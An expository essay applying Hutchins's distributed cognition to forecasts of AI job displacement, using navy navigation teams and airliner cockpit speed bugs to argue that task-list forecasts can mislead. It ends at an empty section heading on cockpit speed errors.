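# Distributed cognition and the automation of work

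## Work as a list of tasks and work as a system of people and tools

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science in which researchers study remembering, calculating and deciding as processes that run through a group of people and their tools. Older cognitive science looked for these processes inside a single head. Edwin Hutchins developed the approach from fieldwork on ships and in aircraft. It bears on automation because, if a skill belongs to an arrangement of people and tools, a new machine changes that arrangement, and the work people do afterwards may not be their old work minus the part the machine took over. Most forecasts of AI's effect on jobs instead start from a list of the tasks in a job, and the forecaster judges whether a machine could do each one. The two approaches can lead to different expectations about how many workers AI will displace, how soon, and from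 what work.

### A job as a list of tasks

Labour economists have treated work as a list of tasks since Autor, Levy and Murnane published *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). The paper takes a "machine's-eye" view of work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, doing a calculation, passing on information or resolving a discrepancy, and asks which of these a computer could do. Computers of the time had to follow explicit rules, so a task counted as "routine" if a programmer could write down in advance what to do in every contingency, as with monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. A task was nonroutine if people could do it but nobody could state the rules they followed. The paper's examples included driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque. Computers have since become better at both, but the method still applies when the set of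 tasks they can do changes.

Cost decides who gets a task. The core of their model fits on one line:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} \, L_N^{\beta}$$

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computing, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine work. L_R and C are added inside the bracket, so a unit of computing replaces a unit of routine labour one for one. Employers therefore buy whichever is cheaper, and the wage for routine work falls in step with the price of computing. The bracketed term and the L_N term are multiplied, so an extra hour of nonroutine work is worth more when more routine work gets done. When computing gets cheaper, firms in the model do more routine work and use computers for all of the increase, while some workers move to nonroutine work, where relative pay has risen. The model assumes that every worker supplies one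 unit of labour wherever it earns most, so nobody becomes unemployed.

The data supported the idea reasonably well. Industries with ten percentage points more routine work in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997, although the routine share explained only a tenth of the variation between industries. From the 1970s on, American work shifted away from routine tasks towards analysis and dealing with people.

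Later economists kept the list of tasks and described more ways technology can change it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, focus on how tasks are divided between labour and capital, and weigh the displacement of workers from old tasks against the appearance of new ones. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, identify four possible effects: a technology can make workers better at tasks they already do, make machines better at theirs, let machines take over tasks from workers, or create new tasks. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all use task-based measures of "exposure", which score how far AI could do or speed up the tasks in an occupation's official description.

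These economists all accept that a job's list of tasks can change. Autor and colleagues estimated that almost half of the effect of computers on the demand for graduates came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name. In a footnote, they set aside changes in how firms organise production, which they expected to reinforce the shifts they were measuring. Hutchins's work is about how production is organised.

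### The system as the unit of study

Hutchins writes in *Studying Cognition in the Wild* that he trained as a cognitive anthropologist, studied reasoning in public litigation in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea in 1975 and 1976, and later worked for the US Navy, where he built computer-based training systems and then observed navigators on the bridge. From 1989 his main field sites were in commercial aviation, and he retired from the University of California, San Diego, in 2014.

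Hutchins studies the functional system, meaning the people, tools and procedures that together produce a result. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, draw its boundary around whatever takes part in the process, wherever those parts are. The best-known case is the navigation team of a navy ship. Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, grants that for some phenomena the right boundary is the skin or skull of one person.

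Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, describes queuing for service as a public way of recording who arrived when. Suppose a bakery with one counter aims to serve customers in the order they came. Neither the assistant nor any customer has to memorise that order, because each customer only needs to know whom to stand behind. The line records the full order, and it stays up to date when someone gives up and leaves. The functional system here consists of the customers, the assistant, the counter, perhaps a strip of tape on the floor, and a shared habit of seeing a row of people as a queue. The habit is necessary because the same people could stand in the same row for a group photograph, and their positions would not show who should be served next.

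A representational state is the form that information has at one moment in one medium. In the bakery, the order in which customers stand is a representational state. If the owner installs a machine that gives out numbered tickets, the same information takes the form of numbers on slips of paper and a lit number above the counter. In *Some simple definitions in Distributed Cognition (DCog)*, Perry describes problem solving as a process in which people and tools turn one representational state into another until they reach one that represents the solution.

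The ticket is also a cognitive artefact, an object made to hold or transform information for its users. Hutchins (1999), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, gives a string round the finger, a calendar, a shopping list and a computer as examples. A person who writes something down does the same job of remembering with different skills, including writing and reading. Hutchins warns against thinking that this strengthens memory itself, and the skills that the artefact replaces may weaken.

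Hutchins and his colleagues study how such a system works through what they call cognitive ethnography, which combines long observation of real work with interviews, video, and enough training in the trade to understand what people are doing. Observation is needed because people use things in ways that no designer planned. Hollan and colleagues report that airline pilots routinely put the test pattern up on the weather radar to remind themselves that a final transfer of fuel is under way. No manual or job description would include that. Someone who spent a month in the bakery might notice that the assistant glances at the length of the queue to decide when to put another tray in the oven. The assistant's job description is "serves customers". It doesn't mention reading the queue, or keeping people in order, because the customers do that themselves.

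The method requires researchers to commit to one field and learn it, so they end up with close knowledge of only a handful of workplaces. The government ratings that Autor and colleagues used covered more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. A forecaster studying a whole economy therefore has good reason to use a list of tasks.

### Goals and operations

"AI changes the task" can mean that AI changes the goal of the work or that it changes the operations, and mixing up the two causes much confusion. The goal is the result the work is meant to produce, and an operation is what a particular person or machine does to produce it. The ticket machine does not change the bakery's goal, since people still get their bread in order of arrival, but customers now take a slip and watch a display instead of standing behind someone. If the bakery switched to orders for collection at an agreed time, the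 goal would change, and order of arrival would no longer matter.

Norman's *The Power of Representation* uses a game to show that the same goal can require very different operations. Two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, no digit can be picked twice, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Suppose one player has 8, 4 and 5, and the other has 2 and 3 and is about to move. Most people have to stop and do sums to find the right move. But if the nine digits are written in a three-by-three square so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game becomes noughts and crosses, and a glance shows that the second player must take the 6 to block a diagonal. The problem hasn't changed, but people can now solve it by looking instead of doing arithmetic. Norman adds that for a computer, the arithmetic version is easier.

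A machine may achieve a worker's goal through operations very different from the worker's. Autor and colleagues pointed out that cash machines took over many of the functions of bank tellers, although they could not check a signature or make polite conversation while counting out the money. A job is therefore not necessarily safe just because no machine can do what the worker does.

The distinction also explains why people can still have work to do after a tool takes over an operation. Hollan and colleagues note that the thinking needed to use a tool differs from the computation the tool performs. Someone who works out a bill on a calculator does no addition, but has to press the right keys and notice when the total looks absurd, operations that did not exist before the calculator.

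### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the case against forecasting from a list runs as follows.

1. What each person has to do depends on the arrangement of the whole system.
2. A new machine changes the arrangement.
3. So the operations people carry out afterwards differ from those they carried out before.
4. So a forecast that starts from today's list of tasks can mislead.

Each person's part depends on the whole almost by definition, because an operation is a contribution to a joint result, and what remains for one contributor depends on what the others supply. Hutchins acknowledges that distributed cognition is a way of looking, that it "makes no empirical claims", and that no set of observations could prove or disprove it. But observation can show how strong the dependence is in a given place. For example, the way customers arrange themselves greatly affects how the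 assistant serves them but hardly affects how she slices a loaf.

New machines vary in how much they change the system of people and tools around them. In emergency medicine, *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) reports that designers often fail to foresee the routes that information really takes, and that coordination breaks down when a new system disrupts established patterns of communication. By contrast, *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of studies of generative AI by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, found that traditional companies often changed very little in how they organised work, even where individual workers became more productive. Those companies may not have reorganised yet, or their AI tools may have fitted into existing jobs with little disturbance, in which case a list of tasks would have been adequate for forecasting. *Channels and Substrates* (2026) criticises designers' tendency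 to treat AI as an independent agent to insert into a workflow, which rests on the same assumption as the task list, that one part changes and the rest stays as it was.

Rearranging people and tools does not necessarily change the operations each person performs, and only study of the workplace can show whose work it alters and how much. The classic examples of such changes come from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about the "ironies of automation" in industrial plants. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) summarises her finding that operators of automated systems often had to spend more time watching the automation, interpreting its output and diagnosing its errors, which could be more demanding than the original task. This is good evidence that operations change, but it doesn't show whether the number of operators changes, since a plant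 could have fewer operators who each do harder work.

The conclusion about forecasts describes only a possibility, but researchers who work with task lists have made similar points. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that most exposure scores are fixed for each occupation, even though, on the task view itself, firms may change what a job contains as a technology spreads. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues knew of no academic work that systematically tried to predict new occupations. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, calls for systems that jointly model how organisations are redesigned, how AI spreads and how its abilities grow.

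But the argument doesn't establish whether a forecast of displacement will be too high or too low. Suppose a forecaster credits the bakery's ticket machine with saving the assistant some work. The forecast could be too high, because someone now has to deal with customers who missed their number and find another way of judging when to bake. It could as easily be too low. The forecaster might count calming impatient customers as a safe part of the job because no machine can do it. If the owner then takes orders by phone and leaves the loaves in lockers, customers no longer wait at a counter, and the shop doesn't need anyone to calm them. The forecast could also get the number of jobs right but the date wrong, because the owner has to rebuild the shopfront first and the regulars take three years to get used to the lockers.

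## How a navy team fixes its ship's position

Hutchins developed distributed cognition largely by watching US Navy crews work out their ships' positions. He came to the subject almost by accident. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he recounts spending most of a week in November 1980 below decks, studying the people who ran a ship's steam plant. He went up to the navigation bridge for the last few hours, partly for the fresh air, and found the navigators more interesting than the engines. When he began a proper study in 1984, he still meant to study how individuals think. He saw how much of the thinking was spread across the team only after his first period at sea. The book centres on a helicopter carrier he calls the USS Palau. He changed the names of the ship and its crew, but he transcribed the crew's talk from audio recordings of real events.

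For most of a voyage, one person does all the navigation. A team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port or otherwise has little room to manoeuvre, because the calculations may then be more than one person can manage (Hutchins, *Learning to navigate*, 1993). Ships change speed and direction constantly near a dock, where Hutchins once logged 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes. On the Palau, the harbour team had up to ten members and usually produced a new position every three minutes, according to *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book. The goal is the same in harbour as on the open sea, so a list of duties could describe both jobs as "plots the ship's position", even though the work takes up to ten sailors in harbour and only one on the open sea.

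### One fix, from landmark to chart

A fix is a position that navigators work out from observations. The team chooses three landmarks beforehand, such as a tower, a lighthouse and the end of a pier. When a crew member gives the signal over the intercom, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight the landmarks through alidades, which are telescopic sights with a compass scale in view. A bearing taker has to identify a landmark on the shore from its name or description, aim at it, and read the scale at the right moment. This work turns a view of the coast into a three-digit number, such as 042 for a tower that lies 42 degrees clockwise from north.

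The bearing taker then speaks the digits into the intercom, taking care not to talk over anyone. A recorder on the bridge repeats them aloud and writes them in a log, since spoken numbers don't last. The recorder must hear correctly and write fast, but neither the recorder nor the bearing taker has to think about which direction 042 represents.

The plotter turns each bearing into a line on the chart. If a tower bears 042 from the ship, he sets the arm of a hoey, a one-armed protractor, to 42 degrees, which turns the number into a physical angle. He lines the hoey up with north on the chart, slides it until the arm passes through the tower's symbol, and draws a line. The ship must be somewhere on the line that runs from the tower in the opposite direction, 222. Navigators call this a line of position. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship should be where the two cross. A third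 line should pass through the same point, but because of small inaccuracies the three lines usually form a small triangle. Meanwhile, another sailor has measured the depth of water under the ship, which the team can check against the depth printed on the chart.

Last, the plotter uses the ship's course and speed to project where it should be at the next fix. The officer directing the ship can then see where it is heading, and the team can compare the next set of bearings with the projected position.

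Hutchins describes the whole sequence as computation, in which information passes from one medium to another. What the bearing takers see becomes digits, then speech, writing, an angle, a line and finally a position. Nobody on the bridge follows everything at once. Even the navigator in charge, who has done all these jobs and knows the harbour, works mainly by inspecting charts and logs. A lone navigator on the open sea has to do the steps in order because each needs the result of the one before. In a team, this means people depend on each other's results, so the plotter has to wait for the recorder, who has to wait for the bearing takers.

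A mariner in the gCaptain forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation* says that this account matches what he saw on navy bridges between 1972 and 1987. He adds that a second team elsewhere in the ship plotted the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup in case visibility suddenly dropped.

### The three-minute rule

To project the next position, the plotter needs the ship's speed. Suppose two fixes three minutes apart lie 1,500 yards apart on the chart. Someone working with pencil and paper has to remember that speed is distance over time, and also has to convert both units, because a knot is one nautical mile per hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards:

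$$\text{speed} = \frac{1500/2000}{3/60} = \frac{0.75}{0.05} = 15 \text{ knots}$$

An electronic calculator does the divisions, but the user still has to set up the calculation and enter it in the right order. Hutchins's 1990 chapter, as AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* summarises it, compares these methods with two navigators' aids, the nautical slide rule and the nomogram. A nomogram is a set of printed scales, and a ruler laid across the two known values crosses the third scale at the answer. The easiest method needs only the chart. The plotter divides the distance covered in three minutes, in yards, by 100 to get the speed in knots. In practice this means dropping the last two digits, so 1,500 yards gives 15 knots.

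The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. A ship that covers D yards in three minutes covers 20D yards in an hour, or D/100 nautical miles at 2,000 yards to the mile. A nautical mile is actually about 2,025 yards, so the true speed in the example is 14.8 knots. This error of just over 1% cancels out when the plotter reverses the rule to project the next position, because 15 knots converts back to 1,500 yards.

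The trick depends on the team's timetable. If the team took a fix every four minutes, the plotter would have to divide by about 133. Taking one every three minutes does most of the arithmetic in advance, without anyone having to think about it. Hutchins makes the same point about such methods as about written notes: "None of the component cognitive abilities has been amplified" (quoted in Latour's review in the same symposium). The plotter reads a distance off a scale instead of doing a division problem, and most people find that easy.

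A task list would include "calculates speed" whichever method the crew used. A forecaster who credited the pocket calculator with speeding up that task would have been wrong, because the plotter had already stopped doing the arithmetic.

### Work done by earlier generations

The rule also relies on decisions made long before the ship sailed. The nautical mile is close to one minute of latitude, a sixtieth of a degree, so the latitude scale down the side of a chart can also be used to measure distance. Surveyors measured the coast and took the soundings. Mapmakers then had to account for the way lines of longitude draw together towards the poles. On a plain grid with equal spacing for degrees of latitude and longitude, a landmark exactly north-east of a ship near San Diego would appear at about 50 degrees instead of 45, and the plotter would have to correct every line. Mercator's projection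 stretches the map north to south by the same factor as east to west, which keeps the angles right, so the plotter can use a protractor without knowing why it works.

According to Hutchins, earlier navigators left behind both partial results and the means of getting further ones. He treats this slow build-up of structure in the tools as a cognitive process that runs over centuries. *Cognitive Artifacts* adds that ready-made solutions also become built into habits, shared knowledge and the way a group divides its work.

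Latour thinks Hutchins should have gone further. Hutchins writes at one point as though identifying a landmark might be a direct match between the chart and the world, but Latour points out that nautical engineers and cartographers put the landmarks at the tip of Point Loma, at the mouth of San Diego harbour, there with the map in mind. This seems right, and it means the functional system extends beyond the ship. Latour expects traditional psychologists to object that quartermasters may depend on inherited tools for routine work, while the people who invented those tools did their thinking alone. He answers that historians of science have found the same dependence on instruments and colleagues in laboratories. Hutchins's evidence can't settle that dispute, because his navigators worked in an unusually regulated trade with centuries of refinement behind it. People in a job with fewer inherited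 routines might depend less on their surroundings.

All this inherited structure both helps and hinders a new machine. Its designer can build on the existing charts and surveys without repeating them. But *Cognitive Artifacts* also points out that when everyone already knows one technology, an attempt to replace it may meet resistance, because learning takes a lot of effort. That is a reason to expect the change to come later, but not a reason to expect it to be smaller.

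### The same goal by other operations

Navigators in Micronesia, in the western Pacific, cross open ocean between islands with none of this equipment. They passed their methods down by word of mouth. David Lewis sailed under the instruction of island navigators, with no other navigational aids, and found men who still knew the old methods and had used them.

The Micronesian navigator uses the night sky as a compass with 32 points, which mark where particular stars rise and set. To sail from one island to another, the navigator steers by one of these star points. The navigator tracks distance by thinking of a third island off to one side of the route, usually too far away to see. At departure, this island lies under a known star point. The navigator imagines that the canoe stays still while the islands slide past, so the reference island moves back along the horizon from one star point to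 the next. Each shift marks another stretch of the voyage. When the island reaches the point where it would lie as seen from the destination, the canoe should be close to land. If no suitable island exists, the navigator can make one up.

The idea that islands move puzzled Western readers. Hutchins, drawing on work with Geoffrey Hinton, argues that it makes the problem simpler. The navigator has to relate the motions of the canoe, the islands and the stars, and treating the canoe as stationary makes this easier. The navigator can then picture speed, time and distance together, without multiplying numbers. Hutchins believes his account is adequate but says he can't be sure, because he was never able to sail with these navigators.

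*Cognition in the Wild* compares the two traditions using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, which separates what a system computes from the representations and procedures it uses and from the physical things that carry them out. A single description of what has to be computed covers every known technical form of navigation. The differences are all in the representations, procedures and equipment, so someone who had mastered the hoey and the bearing log would be of little use in the canoe.

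The Palau's bridge team likewise uses only one way to find a ship's position. A satellite receiver uses another method and doesn't need to imitate the bearing taker's eye, just as the cash machine didn't need to imitate the teller.

### Errors, and the path from novice to plotter

*Learning from Error* (Seifert and Hutchins, 1989) reports surprisingly high rates of error among navigation teams observed aboard several ships. The errors rarely showed in the positions the teams produced, because team members caught and corrected virtually all of them.

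The third line of position helps the team catch errors. Any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, so two bearings give a position even when one of them is wrong. Suppose a bearing taker 2,000 yards from the tower swaps two digits and reports 024 instead of 042. The plotter's line swings through 18 degrees and misses the ship by about 600 yards. The error wouldn't show with only one other line on the chart, but with two others, the small triangle that the three lines usually form becomes a big one.

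The plotter is also well placed to notice errors because he thinks about the bearing differently from the bearing taker, for whom it can be just three digits on a scale. Seifert and Hutchins found that bearing takers often passed on numbers they could have recognised as implausible if they had thought about the direction each number represented. As an inexpensive remedy, they suggest showing the bearing taker the full 360-degree circle instead of a small part of the scale.

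People also correct one another because they can see and hear what the others are doing. Hutchins uses the term "horizon of observation" for how much of their colleagues' work a person can observe. Seifert and Hutchins expect error detection to be better where people can see more of one another's work, and worse under a heavy workload, which may produce more mistakes while leaving people less attention for one another. Some ships add an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches how the others do the calculations. Having him do calculations too might reduce the number of errors, but the team would probably catch fewer of those that remained. Someone looking only at a list of tasks would see his post as an obvious saving, because he does none of the calculations.

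People catch an error more easily when they understand how it came about. Navy novices begin with the simplest jobs, which involve gathering data, and move on to jobs that involve processing it. They move through the jobs in the same order as the information does, so anyone in a position to see a mistake has usually done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins say that cooperative work doesn't have to be arranged this way, and that nobody seems to have intended it.

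They give an example of how this experience helps. At noon, with the ship directly west of a harbour entrance, someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship travelled in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. A more experienced quartermaster saw at once that the ship couldn't sail to that point and be back on time. Suppose the ship makes 10 knots and is 10 miles out. The novice's mark is 40 miles from the harbour, so the ship would take three hours to reach it and four to return, arriving at 1900. The right method is to set aside one of the four hours for the trip back from the present position, then spend half of the remaining three going west. The ship would turn round after 15 more miles and get back at 1600. The quartermaster's remark identified the novice's mistake, which was to solve a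 more familiar problem than the one he had been given.

Taking bearings is about as routine as a task can be under Autor, Levy and Murnane's definition. A machine that took them would remove a source of error, but also the job in which future plotters learn what a bad bearing looks like. Seifert and Hutchins point out that a working group has to train new members while it does its work, because experienced members keep leaving and inexperienced ones keep arriving. They grant that schools can teach the individual skills but think people can generally only learn to work together on the job. A navy could still cut the bearing takers' posts, but this suggests that it would save money first and run short of good plotters some years later. The same worry has returned in arguments about junior hiring.

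Every team that Seifert and Hutchins watched was doing its job satisfactorily, so their evidence can't show how often such arrangements fail, though some do. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (2026), a review of research on crews, discusses two collisions, one involving the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald and the other the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad, and attributes both to the whole system of people and instruments. The crews had radar and displays with enough data to warn them, but never turned the data into a shared picture they could act on. Hutchins had cautioned that a group doesn't always do better than one person. When he simulated groups of simple neural networks exchanging information, more communication did not always give better results.

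### When the gyrocompass failed

Normally the Palau's bearing takers could read a true bearing straight off the sight, because the gyrocompass supplied the direction of true north. Then, while the ship was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown knocked out the gyrocompass. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, analyses what the team did next. Large ships keep a magnetic compass for such emergencies, as *Compasses*, a chapter from a standard navigation manual, describes. But without the gyrocompass, the sights could give only a relative bearing, the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To get a line for the chart, someone now had to do a sum:

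$$\text{true bearing} = \text{heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation} + \text{relative bearing}$$

The heading is the direction of the bow according to the magnetic compass. Deviation is the error that the ship's magnetism causes in that compass. It changes with the heading, so navigators look it up in a table. Variation is the local angle between magnetic north and true north, which navigators read from the chart. Eastern corrections count as positive, so if the heading is 325 degrees, the deviation 3 degrees east, the variation 14 degrees east and the relative bearing 60 degrees, the sum is 402. Subtracting 360 gives a true bearing of 042.

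Each bearing takes three additions, so a fix takes nine, and the team had to do them while the ship was moving through a harbour. The first three terms are the same for all three landmarks as long as the ship holds its course, so adding them once and keeping the subtotal reduces the whole fix to five additions. One person could keep the subtotal while another added the relative bearings. The difficulty of the work therefore depends on the order in which people add the numbers and on who has which number when.

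The team tried different ways of calculating and of sharing the calculation, in what Hutchins calls a "rather chaotic search", before it arrived at a stable arrangement. He thought the result was what one would hope for from a designer, but his close study of the incident persuaded him that nobody had designed it. Some of the response came from conscious thought, but the division of labour came about as each person adapted to what seemed to be the demands of his own part. For example, the recorder might start handing over numbers with one correction already added because that suits him. The plotter then has less to add and changes his own routine to match, and neither of them needs to picture the whole procedure. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did, although they may have recognised and learned it afterwards.

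That is a strong claim to rest on one crew and one incident. A recording shows what people said and did, but a sailor could have seen the better arrangement and moved towards it without saying so. Hutchins evidently didn't regard the question as closed. In *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*, he describes later returning to his videos with the hypothesis that the team's ability to adapt depended partly on how navigators use their bodies in the work. In a *Book Review* (1997), Graham Button highly praises the observation of the navigators but doubts that it helps to describe a team as a computing machine. He argues that a reader could remove the cognitive vocabulary from Hutchins's descriptions and still understand what the navigators were doing.

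The argument about automation doesn't need that vocabulary either, only the fact that losing one device changed the work of people who had never operated it. The recorder and the plotter worked with numbers and lines, and while the gyrocompass worked, they didn't have to do an addition that was listed in nobody's duties. When it failed, the crew had to do the addition themselves, which is the reverse of automation. A list of what each sailor did the day before wouldn't have shown who would end up doing it. The same crew absorbed all of the extra work before the ship had finished entering harbour, so the case gives no reason to think that a change in people's operations must take years or change how many people there are.

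## How an airliner's cockpit remembers its landing speeds

The Palau's navigators were a team of up to ten with fairly simple tools. An airliner's cockpit has two pilots and many instruments, so the tools' contribution is easier to see there. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins (1995) follows one small job during the approach to landing in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. He is a qualified commercial pilot and had by then watched crews on more than 100 flights, but he gives a stylised account that follows an airline's operations manual because he thought real observations would overwhelm readers who don't fly.

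An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew has to extend slats from the front edge of the wings and flaps from the back edge, which make the wings larger and increase their lift. Each setting has a minimum manoeuvring speed, which leaves a margin above the speed at which the wings stall and the aircraft drops. Fast air puts heavy loads on the flaps, so pilots can't extend everything early and have to change the setting at fairly exact speeds as the aircraft slows. They also have to land fast enough to keep control and to climb away if something goes wrong, but slowly enough to stop on the runway.

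All these speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, which varies from flight to flight. People in aviation call setting them a "killer" item because failing to do so can cause a fatal accident. Hutchins never saw a crew fail to set them.

### From a weight to four marks on a dial

About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew still has time to spare, the pilot who isn't flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display on the instrument panel. In Hutchins's example it is 121,600 pounds. The pilot then opens a booklet that has a card for every 2,000 pounds and turns to the one for 122,000, which gives these speeds:

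| Wing setting | Speed in knots | Marker on the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed, slats and flaps in | 227 | yes |
| Minimum speed, slats out, flaps in | 177 | yes |
| Minimum speed, flaps at 11 degrees | 155 | no |
| Minimum speed, flaps at 15 degrees | 152 | yes |
| Minimum speed, flaps at 28 degrees | 142 | no |
| Minimum speed, flaps at 40 degrees | 137 | no |
| Landing speed, flaps at 28 degrees | 132 | no |
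| Landing speed, flaps at 40 degrees | 128 | yes |

One pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot's airspeed dial has four movable markers on its rim, called speed bugs, which the pilot slides to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots.

Nobody in the cockpit has to do any arithmetic for this. Engineers did it years earlier, much as surveyors and mapmakers did for the navigators. The speed at which a wing stalls rises roughly with the square root of the weight, so the landing speed for a weight of W pounds is about

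$$V = 128 \times \sqrt{\frac{W}{122{,}000}}$$

The next card up, for 124,000 pounds, should therefore give about 129 knots, so rounding 121,600 to the nearest card barely changes the speed. But if the crew misread the weight as 101,600, they would use the card for 102,000 pounds, which should give about 117 knots, 11 knots too slow for the aircraft's actual weight.

Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow down, and the needle moves anticlockwise round the dial. When it nears the marker at 227 knots, the pilot flying calls for the slats and the other pilot moves the lever. The aircraft can now slow safely to 177, and as the needle nears that marker the pilot flying calls for the first flaps. The pilot only has to see that the needle has almost reached a marker, whereas without the markers a pilot at 180 knots would have to remember the number 177, read the dial and compare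 the two numbers. Crews learn to see the dial as a row of regions, one for each stage of extending the slats and flaps, with danger below the last marker. They still have to remember which region goes with which setting, because the regions aren't labelled.

A fifth marker, orange and built into the instrument, shows the target speed on the final approach. The pilot who isn't flying must speak up whenever the speed strays more than five knots from this target. The base of the marker is about ten knots wide on that part of the scale, so it covers five knots on either side of the target. Pilots found for themselves that they could check the limit by seeing whether the needle points at any part of the base, instead of reading the speed and subtracting. The engineer who wrote the specifications for the similar dial in the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that they didn't fix the width of the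 base. The drawings showed it just fitting between two large ticks, so that it would be easy to find without hiding more than one of them.

### What the posted card and the second pilot add

Once the crew has set the markers, the speeds are on the card and on two dials, and perhaps both pilots remember them. During the final approach checklist, each pilot compares the markers on the two dials with each other and with the card. Transposing two digits is probably the most common slip in this job. If one pilot has set a marker at 125 instead of 152, the other dial and the card will both show 152.

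A wrong card is harder to notice, because the two dials will match it and each other. But the card also shows the weight it is for, and pilots normally post it a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can compare the two weights at any time. Someone has to make this comparison to catch a wrong card, because matching dials only show that the speeds were copied correctly.

The division of labour gives the crew another check. The pilot flying calls for a flap setting, and the other pilot can check that the speed is right for it before moving the lever. If one pilot did both jobs, the list of tasks would be the same, but nobody else would check the call. Hutchins thinks the rule was probably meant originally to let the pilot flying keep both hands on the controls while the flaps change the aircraft's pitch.

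In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, a later report for NASA, Hutchins counts the opportunities to catch a mistake when pilots set a new altitude. In the late 1980s, a major airline wanted fewer cases of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. It told the pilot who enters a new altitude to announce it and keep pointing at the display until the other pilot reads it aloud. By his count, this raises the number of opportunities from four to eight with no new equipment, though a rushed crew could still miss all of them.

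Equipment can also take away such chances without anyone intending it. The same report mentions that in the Boeing 727, a wheel spun noisily whenever one pilot adjusted the trim, so the other knew without looking, a cue that was lost in quieter cockpits. In automated aircraft, captains complained of trouble supervising what first officers entered into the flight computer, because each pilot's keypad and screen are hard to see from the other seat.

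### Replacing an ability instead of amplifying it

The speed markers make the cockpit as a whole more reliable, but they do not improve the pilot's memory for numbers. Hutchins therefore thinks it is a mistake to call them a memory aid, as people commonly do. With the markers, the pilot judges distances on a dial instead of recalling and comparing numbers. The markers also move some of the work to an earlier and quieter part of the flight.

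He had said the same of the navigators' calculators and slide rules in *Cognition in the Wild*. He credited Michael Cole and Peg Griffin with explaining that tools still seem like amplifiers because people look at the product, which the user couldn't have produced alone, and not at the process that led to it. McCarty (2019) quotes the passage in *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*.

Hutchins began his aviation research with Donald Norman, according to UCSD's *Distributed Cognition in Aviation*. Norman drew a similar distinction in 1991. Viewed as a system, a person with an artefact can do more than the person alone, but from the user's point of view the artefact has changed the task. Both descriptions fit the speed markers, which explains why an airline could regard them as improving memory while a pilot regards them as another thing to set.

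The new task isn't always easier. Norman describes pill organisers, boxes with compartments for times of day or days of the week, which should let patients look in a compartment instead of remembering a prescription. But somebody has to load the box first. In one study, a patient put twice the recommended medicine into one kind of box. Patients mostly loaded another kind correctly but took more than nine minutes on average.

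Some tools, such as hearing aids, do amplify an ability, and *Cognitive Artifacts* adds that practice tends to make people highly skilled with their tools. A pilot who has flown approaches for years presumably reads a dial very well. But tools that hold or transform information usually seem to replace an ability rather than amplify it, so designers who replace a tool may not know which operations people were using it for.

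Hutchins gives the example of the change from round airspeed dials to speed tapes, which are strips of numbers that scroll past a pointer on a screen. A tape shows the current speed accurately, but it gives little information to a pilot who isn't looking straight at it. A round dial also shows the aircraft's whole range of speeds, and the pilot can tell from the corner of an eye whether the needle is about where it should be. A designer who thinks of the instrument only as a way to read the speed would miss this difference. Many pilots told Hutchins they were uncomfortable with tapes but had difficulty explaining why, and he mentions at least one fatal accident linked to a loss of speed awareness. Many newer airliners still have two pilots, but the flight computer draws the marks for the flap speeds on the tape. The pilots no longer have to slide markers into place, which was the step that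 had replaced remembering the speeds.

Another of his examples concerns a descent. Suppose air traffic control wants an aircraft 10,000 feet lower by the time it reaches a point 40 nautical miles ahead. In an older aircraft such as the DC-10, the pilot works out the rate of descent mentally, with the help of a trick: the Mach number times ten is roughly the number of miles the aircraft covers in a minute. At Mach 0.8 that is 8 miles a minute, so

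$$\text{rate of descent} = \frac{10{,}000}{40/8} = 2{,}000 \text{ feet per minute}$$

Some Boeing aircraft instead show a green arc on the map display, marking where the aircraft will reach the chosen altitude if it keeps descending at its present rate. The pilot enters the altitude and adjusts the descent until the arc lies just short of the point. Hutchins observes that the pilot isn't doing the division, and the computer isn't solving the whole problem, because it has no record that this altitude belongs to that point. The task "calculates rate of descent" therefore can't be assigned to either the pilot or the machine alone. However, the pilot's remaining part is to supply information that the computer lacks. If the crew also enters the restriction into the flight computer, the automation can fly the descent without anyone matching an arc to a point. So a person and a machine sharing an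 operation today is weak evidence that they will continue to share it.

### How cockpits get speeds wrong

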